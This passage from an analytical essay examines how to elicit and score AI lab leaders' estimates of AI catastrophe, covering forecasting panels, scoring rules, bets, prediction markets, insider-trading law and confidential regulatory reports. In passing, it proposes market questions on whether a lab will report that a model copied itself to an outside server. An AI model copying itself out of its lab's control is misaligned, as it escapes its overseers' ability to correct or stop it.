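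Even a disaster that leaves the courts and banks running may not happen for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) concludes that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extinction risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The alternatives are to ask about nearer events, test the forecasters on other questions, or score them against one another.

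### Smaller disasters and nearer dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Many of its questions would suit lab leaders. An earlier wave, covered in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about near-term progress on a benchmark from the research group METR that measures the length of tasks AI can complete.

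The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of Wave 9, which surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question asked whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two expert medians gives roughly 15% by 2031, a forecast that an organiser could score within five years.

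The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The unconditional figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert's estimate of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
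| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The same article presents Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but he specified neither extinction nor a date, so an organiser could not score his estimate even if the outcome were clear.

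Conditional questions can also be scored with a proper rule, if the organiser cancels those whose condition fails. For example, a leader might forecast how much money Americans will report losing to cybercrime in 2028 under slow and rapid AI progress. The panel's median was $35 billion if progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Only one scenario will happen, and the leader gains nothing by lying about either. Scoring works here because the answer doesn't affect which question is cancelled, whereas extinction would prevent scoring in exactly the cases where a high estimate was right.

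The questions need careful wording, though. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because those models had already been released. Somebody also has to decide whether progress was slow or rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a question that asked what percentage of the 2030 panel would choose "rapid", which the institute's report then presented as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress is 5% likely, and expects 60% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The respondent's correct answer is 12.5%, more than double the probability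 they give to rapid progress.

A leader's score on cybercrime forecasts doesn't test their catastrophe estimate. An organiser could link the two by asking leaders to state in advance how particular events would change that estimate. Suppose a leader puts catastrophe at 20%, sees a 30% chance of a deadly AI incident by 2031, and says that such an incident would raise the catastrophe estimate to 40%. To be consistent, the leader should lower the estimate to about 11% if no such incident occurs by then. In 2031 the organiser can score the 30% forecast and ask for a new catastrophe estimate. A leader who still says 20% would need to explain why, although other news could legitimately have offset the expected change.

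### What has resolved from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament was designed partly to find out whether good short-range forecasters hold particular views about extinction. AI experts and superforecasters argued for months and hardly changed their views. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their estimates of the risk from all causes combined. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. Participants also answered many questions with earlier dates. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions have resolved.

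Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

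On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% would get a Brier penalty of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% would get 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were further off on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, for example. Neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

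Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction risk. However, 38 questions measure skill rather poorly, so noise could be hiding a weak relationship. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistent forecasters from lucky ones, but answering that many would take a lot of the eight lab leaders' time.

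Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassment. Presumably optimists can do this too.

The format of the question mattered too. In a separate survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds rather than percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of a million, which surprised the institute's staff. Scoring would do little to settle which format better reflects people's beliefs, because someone who believed the chance was one in 100 million but reported 1% would lose only $100 on the $1 million stake.

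### Weighting leaders by a test

The American mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in the 1980s for questions that have no answer yet. The organiser adds about ten test questions whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser does, or soon will. Experts who do well on the test questions then count for more in the combined answer to the real question.

For each quantity an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which should exceed the truth with probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%. If the expert judges uncertainty well, 5% of the true answers will fall below the low figure, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high figure. The calibration score is the probability that an expert who judged uncertainty perfectly would, by chance, miss these shares by at least as much:

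calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s ln(s/e))

N is the number of test questions, s is the actual share of answers in each of the four intervals, e is the expected share, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher for experts who give narrow ranges. Multiplying the two gives the weight:

weight = calibration × information, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff

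Suppose the true answers to ten questions all fall inside one leader's ranges, five on each side of the middle. That leader's calibration score is about 0.55. A more confident leader gives narrower ranges, and three answers fall below them, three fall above them, and two fall on each side of the middle. This leader's calibration score is about 0.002. Even with an information score three times as high, the more confident leader would get about a hundredth of the other's weight.

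Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that had used the method between 2006 and 2015. They set the weights with 80% of the test questions and checked the combined forecasts on the rest. On a measure that multiplies calibration by information, weighted combinations beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weighting was better calibrated on the held-back questions. Most of the studies were about quantities such as volcanic hazards or the spread of disease, where a test question can closely resemble the real one, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes from which to write test questions.

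Another problem is that the test rewards lab leaders only for honest answers to the test questions. A leader could prepare carefully for ten questions about computing power and security incidents, earn most of the weight, and still shade the catastrophe estimate as much as before. The shading would then do more damage, because the combined estimate would mostly reflect that leader's answer.

### Scoring answers against other people's

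Reciprocal scoring does not use the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Forecasters who expect the other group to look hard for the truth should therefore do the same.

The weakness is that forecasters can win with any answer they share. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win only if they all give the same number of future pandemic deaths. None of them gains by switching alone, whether they all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The researchers suggest including at least one forecaster whom everybody knows to be conscientious, so that the others have to match that person's work.

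In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases and oil prices. On the main measure, people under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people under Brier scoring, and both groups were more accurate than a third group that knew it would not be scored. Those under reciprocal scoring were predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, not one another's, and the superforecasters in the study were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. The result supports scoring people against a skilled panel with its own reason to be accurate, which is quite different from scoring rival chief executives against each other.

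Reciprocal scoring would probably reward herding among lab leaders. The leader in the earlier example has a public prior of 10%, private evidence pointing to 40% and an honest estimate of 21%. This leader expects rivals' evidence to centre on 21%, and expects them to combine it with the same prior, which gives about 15%. The leader's best report is therefore 15%, the same figure that fear for reputation produced. If the rivals reason this way too, the best report falls to 12%, and then towards 10%. Eventually everyone reports the prior and nobody reveals their private evidence. Karger and colleagues avoid this in their model by assuming that forecasters start with no prior view. They also cite a theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen that such schemes elicit common knowledge.

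The main reason to ask leaders for estimates is that they have private evidence. Karger and colleagues recognise that people may suppress facts the other group doesn't have, and recommend large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. With four leaders on the other team, the chance that they all miss it is 66%, and it is probably higher for an unpublished safety test.

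An outside panel would not know about the test either, but its answers would at least be harder to copy if they stayed sealed. AI models could serve as the panel, and the institute now collects their forecasts regularly. In September 2026, the median forecast from four models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, with answers from 1.5% to 7.5%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers still need to learn how far the skill extends to unusual ones. However, grading lab leaders against models that their own companies had trained would be awkward.

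The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, deals with copying more cleverly. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer. The score for the answer is:

ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

Prelec uses a geometric average and adds a second score for the accuracy of the predictions. Suppose five of eight leaders give estimates above 10%, when the predictions had averaged 40%. The actual share is 62.5%, so each of the five scores ln(0.625/0.40), or about 0.45. The other three each score about −0.47. An answer scores well when it is more common than people predicted, and a popular answer scores zero if everyone predicted how popular it would be.

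The method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A leader who privately thinks the risk is above 10% will tend to expect more of the others to share that view than a leader who doesn't. The first leader therefore thinks the others underestimate how common the view is, which makes it the best answer to give. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the method improves honesty in online surveys. But Prelec's proof requires a very large group with a common prior, and in a group of eight, one answer moves the actual share by 12.5 percentage points. The method also measures what people believe, and they may all be wrong.

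Skill at predicting other people's views should not be mistaken for skill at predicting disasters. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted the others' answers gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. They may have been better judges of risk, but it is also easier to predict a group's views when they are close to your own.

### Prizes for the single best forecast

Giving a single prize to the most accurate leader would remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Suppose all eight leaders believe that a serious AI incident next year is 25% likely. If they all say so, they split the prize and each gets an eighth. If one leader says 24% instead, that leader will be closest if no incident happens, and so has a 75% chance of winning the whole prize. Even saying 100% would give a leader a 25% chance of the whole prize, which is worth twice as much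 as an honest answer.

Once everyone sees this, the stable outcome is for six leaders to say 0% and two to say 100%. Each of the six then expects a sixth of 75% of the prize, and each of the two expects half of 25%, so all eight expect 12.5%. The average of their reports is 25%, but no leader has reported that figure, and readers would think the leaders sharply disagreed.

When forecasters also have private evidence, a single prize leads them to give it too much weight. Marinovic and colleagues explain that an honest forecast has the best chance of being right, but many rivals will be near it. A forecaster who moves slightly away from the consensus is almost as likely to win and would share the prize with noticeably fewer people. They estimate from 1,318 forecasts of US growth in Business Week's survey between 1972 and 2004 that forecasters gave private information a weight of 0.27 instead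 of an honest 0.13. If expected growth were 3% and private evidence pointed to 5%, an honest forecaster would say about 3.3% and the typical forecaster in the survey about 3.5%.

The researchers could not rule out that these forecasters cared only about winning. The researchers also assumed in their calculation that each year is independent of the last, which is not very realistic.

In theory a contest could cancel out reputational herding, but only if the two incentives balanced exactly. An organiser cannot measure a chief executive's fear of ridicule and set the prize to match. It would be safer to pay each leader according to their own score alone. Publishing a ranking could recreate the contest even without a prize. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes leaderboards that rank forecasters by their accuracy relative to other participants. If eight famous leaders were ranked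 this way, newspapers would surely report who came first.

### How the leaders' own forecasts have turned out

Lab leaders often give dates for what AI will be able to do, but rarely probabilities. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was already true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the prediction around the same time and judged it wrong on the most straightforward reading. In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could figure out novel insights. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved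 the date to the end of that year or the next.

None of these can receive a Brier score as it stands. Amodei, for example, didn't say how confident he was. If he was wrong, his penalty would be 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%.

As a group, the leaders have done better than many people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were a little too optimistic, while superforecasters, AI researchers and the public predicted progress that was too slow. Readers who took "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done fairly well. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like those in the Millennium Prize was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues noted that the great majority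 of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would score well over eighteen months of unusually fast progress, and lab leaders have a commercial reason to predict it in any year. They also know their own release schedules and can order more work on a goal they have announced. Their record is still evidence about the speed of AI development, which affects the risk. If the leaders are right that progress will be rapid, the panel's own conditional estimates suggest raising the risk estimate from 2% to 5% by 2050, and from 5% to 10% by 2100.

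That still leaves a wide gap between the panel's estimate and that of a leader who says 25%. Closing it would require knowing how dangerous very capable AI is once it exists and whether safeguards would hold, and the leaders' successful predictions about coding and mathematics help little with those questions. Forecasts about incidents are more relevant. A leader who had given accurate probabilities for break-ins, accidents and failed safety tests over several years would deserve some extra trust about larger failures, although a catastrophe might happen in a way that none of the smaller incidents had.

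## Bets and prediction markets on catastrophe

An organiser who scores forecasts has to supply the reward, whereas in a bet the people who disagree put up the money. A leader who bets on a number they don't believe risks losing money to someone who notices.

### How a price reveals belief

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes $100 billion of damage by the end of 2031, and it trades at 15 cents. A leader who thinks the event 25% likely values the contract at 25 cents and should buy it, while one who thinks it 5% likely should sell. Trading stops when nobody wants to buy or sell at the current price, so the price is a rough average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each is willing to risk. *Prediction markets* (Collins) cites a study in which prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets predicted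 US presidential elections better than professional polls 74% of the time.

A financial stake could offset leaders' fear for their reputations, because shading an estimate could lose them money. If a leader says 10% in public, anybody can offer to pay them 15 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. A leader who really believes 10% should be glad to sell, but one who believes 25% would expect to lose 10 cents a contract, or $100,000 on a million contracts. A refusal would be some evidence that the leader's real estimate is higher, though executives have other good reasons to refuse, including the law.

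Traders can see the market's current price, so leaders could learn from it or copy it, much as they can in a series of interviews. An organiser can prevent this with a sealed bet. Each leader writes down the price at which they would switch from buying to selling, and the organiser then draws a price at random between 0 and 100 cents. The leader buys from the organiser if the draw is below the sealed figure and sells to the organiser if it is above. A false figure can't improve the price and can only put the leader on the wrong side of the trade. For the same stake, a leader who gives a false figure loses exactly as much by it on average as under the Brier score.

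### A contract nobody can collect

No one could ever collect on a contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone, so its payout is worth nothing to a trader, whether they think extinction is 1% or 90% likely. A trader might still pay a few cents for the contract, hoping to resell it before the deadline, but that price would depend on other traders' moods.

The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives the next ten years, does pay its winners, but its price is just as uninformative. A trader would compare it with a savings account. Both pay if humanity survives and are worthless if it doesn't, so the trader's belief about extinction doesn't affect the choice between them. At 5% interest, 61 cents saved today grows to about $1 in ten years. The contract would therefore trade at about 61 cents however likely traders thought extinction was, and a careless reader would conclude that they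 put the chance of extinction at 39%.

### When the sceptic pays first

A bet on extinction can reward the pessimist if the sceptic pays in advance. Suppose a sceptic hands over $100 now, and the pessimist repays an amount R if the world survives. Ignoring interest, a pessimist who gives extinction a probability p gains on average if:

(1 − p) × R < $100

The pessimist, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, accepts any repayment R up to $133. A sceptic at 1% expects to be repaid 99% of the time and needs at least $101. Both would accept any amount between the two, and the amount they agree on reveals something about their beliefs.

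Over ten years, interest exceeds this gap. At 5% a year, $100 in the bank grows to $163, so the sceptic has no reason to accept $133. If both count interest at 5%, the acceptable range rises to between $165 and $217. But a borrower who saw no risk of catastrophe, and who would otherwise borrow at a little over 8% a year, would also agree to repay $217. An observer who doesn't know the borrower's interest rate can't tell that person from one who puts the risk at 25%.

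The pessimist also has to spend the money. A pessimist who saves it will have $163 and owe R if the world survives, so the probability of extinction again does not affect the decision.

The best-known bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI will probably kill everyone. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 in early 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody has aligned with human values ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" then. Yudkowsky could therefore lose even if AI had taken control of everything and left a few people alive.

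Caplan regards the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, because at that rate $100 would double by 2030 anyway. He would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could never collect afterward. According to the terms, Yudkowsky was trying to use Caplan's perfect betting record to keep the world from ending, so he may not have been betting for the money.

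*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the same date. The table shows the lowest probability of doom at which each pessimist would gain from his bet, for different real interest rates at which he could otherwise have borrowed.

| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky (13 years) | Colbourn (just under 4 years) |
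|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | about 46% |
| 5% | 6% | about 39% |

Yudkowsky's bet is consistent with almost any serious level of worry. Colbourn's bet is much more informative about his belief, if he took it for the money, because interest has less time to build up.

Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, as he thinks real pessimists would. This is a fair challenge to somebody who is nearly certain of doom, but it is weaker against a lab leader who puts the risk at 25% and so still sees a 75% chance of having to repay the loan. It is weaker still against a billionaire, because an extra $10 million before the end buys almost nothing they couldn't already have. For the same reason, paying in advance hardly rewards a rich pessimist for being right.

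The sceptic also takes a risk, because a pessimist who spends the money may be unable to repay it. If the two leave the money with a trustee until the deadline, the pessimist can't spend it before the world ends, and so again has no reason to bet.

### Bets on survivable events

Either side of a bet can collect if the event leaves people, courts and banks in place. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a bet agreed on X in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so MacAskill's side should want the bet only if they think such growth is more than 20% likely.

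That 20% assumes a dollar is worth the same to the winners either way. If they expected a booming economy to make them so rich that a dollar would be worth only half as much to them, they would need to believe the probability was at least 33%. A disaster could distort prices in either direction. Survivors of an economic collapse might value a dollar more than they do today, in which case people would pay more for a disaster contract than its probability justifies, as they do for insurance. If the disaster wrecked the payment system, the contract would be worth less.

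A bet can also cover good and bad outcomes together. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether for better or worse. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which Caplan pays Karnofsky $5,000 if the economy changes dramatically in either direction by the end of 2044. Caplan decides whether the conditions have plausibly been met, which works only because Karnofsky trusts him. A bet between rival lab leaders would need an outside judge.

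A market can overstate the probability of a rare disaster even when every winning bettor could collect. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI disaster kills a million people within five years, it trades at 2 cents, and a sceptic is certain that this won't happen. To bet against it, the sceptic has to lock up 98 cents for five years to earn 2 cents. The same money would earn about 27 cents at 5% interest. If the exchange paid no interest on deposits, betting would be the better investment only if the price were above 22 cents. A price of 2 cents, or even 20, might therefore mean only that nobody found it worthwhile to push it lower.

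Warning signs are easier to trade on because many of these bets can be settled within a year. Traders could bet on whether a lab will report that a model copied itself to an outside server, or whether a government will order a lab to halt a training run. Less interest builds up over that time, and traders learn from frequent results. Readers still couldn't infer anything about extinction from the price unless the leaders also stated how each event would change their catastrophe estimates.

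In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction-market contracts and can block some that concern disasters. Congress singled out contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct. On 4 December 2026 the agency approved a rule for these contracts, which Gayed (2026) describes in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. The rule calls for a public-interest review instead of an automatic ban, and applies only when the contract's payout depends on the listed activity. An exchange that listed a contract on a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus could therefore expect a review, but a contract on deaths from an accidental AI failure might not require one.

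### Thin trading and manipulation

A market needs people willing to trade, and even popular AI questions can attract little money. By early November 2026, trading on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* totaled $319,365. A market restricted to eight lab leaders could easily go weeks without a trade.

An organiser can get round this with an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell. The best-known version uses a formula that the economist Robin Hanson based on the logarithmic score. A trader who moves the price from a to b eventually receives:

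L × ln(b / a) if the event happens

L × ln[(1 − b) / (1 − a)] if it doesn't

L sets the size of the stakes, and a negative result is a loss. Suppose L is $100,000, the price is 10%, and a leader who thinks the probability is 25% moves the price to match. The leader gains about $91,600 if the event happens and loses about $18,200 if it doesn't, for an average gain of about $9,200 if the 25% estimate is right. The organiser pays for the information and can lose up to about $230,000 in a market that opens at 10%.

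The same formula gives the expected cost of manipulating the market. Suppose a leader thinks the probability of catastrophe is 25%, and the market price is also 25%. If the leader pushes the price down to 10% to reassure investors, they expect to lose $9,200 on the bet. But if they own $5 billion of shares and the lower price raises the value of those shares by 0.1%, they gain $5 million.

Other traders can undo such manipulation, and anyone who also believes the probability is 25% would expect to make $9,200 by moving the price back. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) reviews evidence that this happens. In several public markets where somebody seemed to be manipulating the price, others traded against them and reduced the effect. One laboratory experiment found that manipulators did not make prices less accurate, while another found that the effect depended on how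 closely the traders' private evidence agreed. These results are encouraging for large markets, but in a market of eight lab leaders, everyone who could correct the price might also own AI shares and prefer to leave it low. Outsiders would have fewer conflicts of interest, but they haven't seen the unreleased models.

### What happened inside companies

A lab could instead run a market among its employees. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied such markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, which they call Firm X but had named as Koch Industries in their 2013 draft.

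| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Whether the company would meet its quarterly goals | Weekly sales and the appeal of new car features | Commodity prices, the economy and politics |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | 58 chosen employees |
| Trades per participant | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 of prizes a quarter | Raffle for a few $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

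The markets did well, considering how little the traders stood to gain. At Ford, the sales market's average squared error was 25% lower than the company expert's, although a difference this large could arise by luck about one time in ten. Google and Koch had no official forecasts, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the markets with the ranges that in-house experts had set when designing the contracts. The markets were more accurate at both firms, but the experts may not have tried very hard.

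Prices in Google's prediction markets were too optimistic about outcomes that were good for the company. Ford's traders overrated the new car features, though Ford still relied on their trading when it decided against an in-car vacuum cleaner. An earlier paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that Google's bias was stronger on days when the company's share price was rising. New employees were more optimistic, and people who sat within a few feet of one another tended to make similar trades. They may have been sharing information or copying one another, but in either case a lab with an open-plan office should expect the same pattern.

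The bias in Google's markets had disappeared by the end of the period, as experienced traders bet against it and made money. Traders would get that kind of experience from markets on missed safety deadlines or failed tests, but not from markets on catastrophe, where a contract might run for ten years without settling.

Google employees who worked on a project, or had a friend who did, made about 10% of the trades. They leaned towards optimism and broke even overall. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. A lab might therefore learn more about a model's dangers from experienced staff on other teams than from the people who built it.

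Google employees were willing to bet on bad news. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders gave it very poor odds of succeeding. One of the company's leaders told staff, to laughter, that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and changed the search. Google filled the post that quarter.

There is less evidence on whether managers will trade. A senior manager started the Koch market, partly to reduce colleagues' overconfidence, and 57 of the 58 people invited took part. That suggests busy people will join when their company takes a market seriously. They were mostly betting on events outside the company, though, and a chief executive who bet on a safety failure at the lab would be betting against his or her own work. Company markets also have a mixed record beyond these three firms, according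 to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*.

### Inside information

Lab leaders' bets would be informative because they know things that other traders don't, such as the results of unpublished safety tests. For the same reason, many of the bets could be illegal. US commodities law allows some trading on private knowledge. For example, a farmer whose harvest has failed may still trade wheat futures. But the CFTC's anti-fraud rule forbids people from trading for themselves on an employer's confidential information, and safety test results belong to the lab. A board could perhaps give its chief executive permission to trade on them. A company with publicly traded shares would then have to consider securities law as well, because the bet might reveal something that shareholders hadn't heard.

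Prosecutors have begun to charge people with betting on inside information. In April 2026 they charged Gannon Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier, with using classified information about the capture of Venezuela's president to win more than $400,000 on Polymarket. A month later they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, as Allyn (2026) reports in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*. They say he used internal data to bet on the most searched-for person of 2025. The CFTC has brought a separate civil case. Google put him on leave and called such betting a serious breach of its policies.

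The courts have not yet decided how far the law reaches. In September, Spagnuolo asked a judge to dismiss the charges. Van Dyke is due to stand trial in New York. Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports that the trial will have to address whether his contracts were swaps, a type of financial contract that the CFTC oversees.

OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on Polymarket and similar sites, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI's policy forbids employees to use such information for personal gain, and expressly includes prediction markets. Apple has a similar policy, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). Haque (2026), in *Could a prediction market bet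 get you fired by your bank?*, found that at least half of America's systemically important banks limit their employees' personal trades.

Lab leaders could still bet legally on questions on which they have no confidential information, but the public would learn least from those bets. An organiser could run a market with play money, as Google did, and give the prizes to charity. This might remove the personal gain, but a change in price after a leader's trade could still reveal confidential information.

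Lab leaders can also influence the result. A leader who had bet that an AI incident would happen could weaken a safeguard, while one who had bet against it could delay reporting it until the contract expired. Delayed reporting is easier to imagine, because the lab is often the first to know about an incident and sometimes the only one. An organiser could allow leaders to bet only against disasters, so that they would at least lose money if one happened. But then a leader who thought a disaster was more likely than the market price implied could not trade, and nobody would know whether leaders who didn't bet were worried or just uninterested.

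### Shares as a stake

A founder with $5 billion of shares has far more money at stake in AI than any of these bets would involve. One might argue that the founder already expresses a belief by keeping the shares, since people who expected a catastrophe would sell.

The argument fails for extinction for the same reason the survival contract did. Shares are worthless if everyone dies, but so are cash, bonds and houses. A founder who thought extinction was 50% likely might spend more today, but would have no reason to prefer a different investment.

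Shareholdings reveal a little more about disasters with survivors. Suppose a founder expects that an AI disaster would lead governments to close the labs, and that the shares would then lose 90% of their value. A founder who thinks such a disaster is 25% likely would still expect to profit from keeping the shares if they would rise by more than 30% without a disaster. Many people who run AI companies probably expect a much larger rise. A founder who keeps the shares could therefore still put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, or higher if they are optimistic enough about profits.

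The shares also make the founder's smaller bets harder to interpret. In this example, the founder would lose $4.5 billion in the disaster, so they might buy disaster contracts as insurance even if they thought the contracts were overpriced. If a leader without such a fortune made the same purchase, it would indicate that they were alarmed.

Founders may keep their shares for reasons unrelated to risk. Selling can mean a large tax bill and fewer votes, which a founder who is frightened of AI may want to keep to slow the company down. Selling is ambiguous too, since anyone with nearly all their wealth in one company has good reason to diversify. A large sale straight after a worrying safety test would be much better evidence of what the founder believed, but it might be criminal insider trading if the test results were still secret.

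## Confidential reports to regulators

A regulator could require lab leaders to state their catastrophe estimates, keep the individual answers secret and publish only the combined results. Unlike the other designs, this one could make refusal illegal. But the regulator could also delay a company's product or fine the company, and leaders would have that in mind when they answered.

### A form for a named officer

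The form would ask every lab the same questions, so that the answers at least refer to the same disaster. Suppose a law makes each lab's chief executive personally responsible for filling it in twice a year. It might ask for:

1. the probability that an AI system causes more than 50 deaths in a single incident by the end of 2031, and the probability that AI kills at least a billion people by 2036, both assuming that today's laws stay in place
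2. a range around each figure, such as 5% to 30% around a best estimate of 12%
3. how much of that risk comes from the officer's own lab
4. the reasons, including any unpublished test result that changed the estimate

The regulator would publish the median estimate and perhaps the spread. With only eight labs, even those figures could reveal part of a newcomer's answer.

The form should go to a named person because a company as a whole doesn't hold a belief. A figure drafted by a safety team, softened by lawyers and approved by the board may be nobody's opinion. A chief executive could still sign what the lawyers wrote, but might then have to defend it to the regulator's staff.

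Written reasons would help the staff tell herding from honest agreement. If five leaders all report about 15%, the staff could check whether they cite the same incidents, or whether two describe alarming tests of their own and still give the industry's usual number. The second pattern would be better evidence of herding than any statistic calculated from eight answers.

### A reader who can act

Confidentiality removes most of the pressure from headlines and investors, which leaves the wish to please the regulator, or to steer it.

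Whether leaders understate or overstate the risk depends on how the regulator uses their estimates. Suppose it delays any model whose maker reports a risk above 10%. A leader who believes the risk is 12% then has a good reason to report 9%. If several leaders do this, the published median will be about 9% and look like a consensus, although nobody copied anybody. If the regulator instead slows the whole industry when the median is high, a lab that has fallen behind might gain by reporting 40%, much as the Fed's non-voters seem to have exaggerated their inflation forecasts.

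The money at stake in a delayed release is far larger than the fines in current state law. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a new model would bring in a tenth of that daily revenue, a 60-day delay would put off about $1.1 billion of sales. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which is roughly eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, and the state would have to prove that the statement was misleading.

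Banks have been in a similar position for about twenty years. International rules let large banks estimate the probability that each borrower will default. The rules then use those estimates to set how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) the bank must hold. Under the original formula, a bank needed about €7.4 million of capital for a standard €100 million corporate loan if it reported a 1% chance of default, and about €5.6 million if it reported 0.5%.

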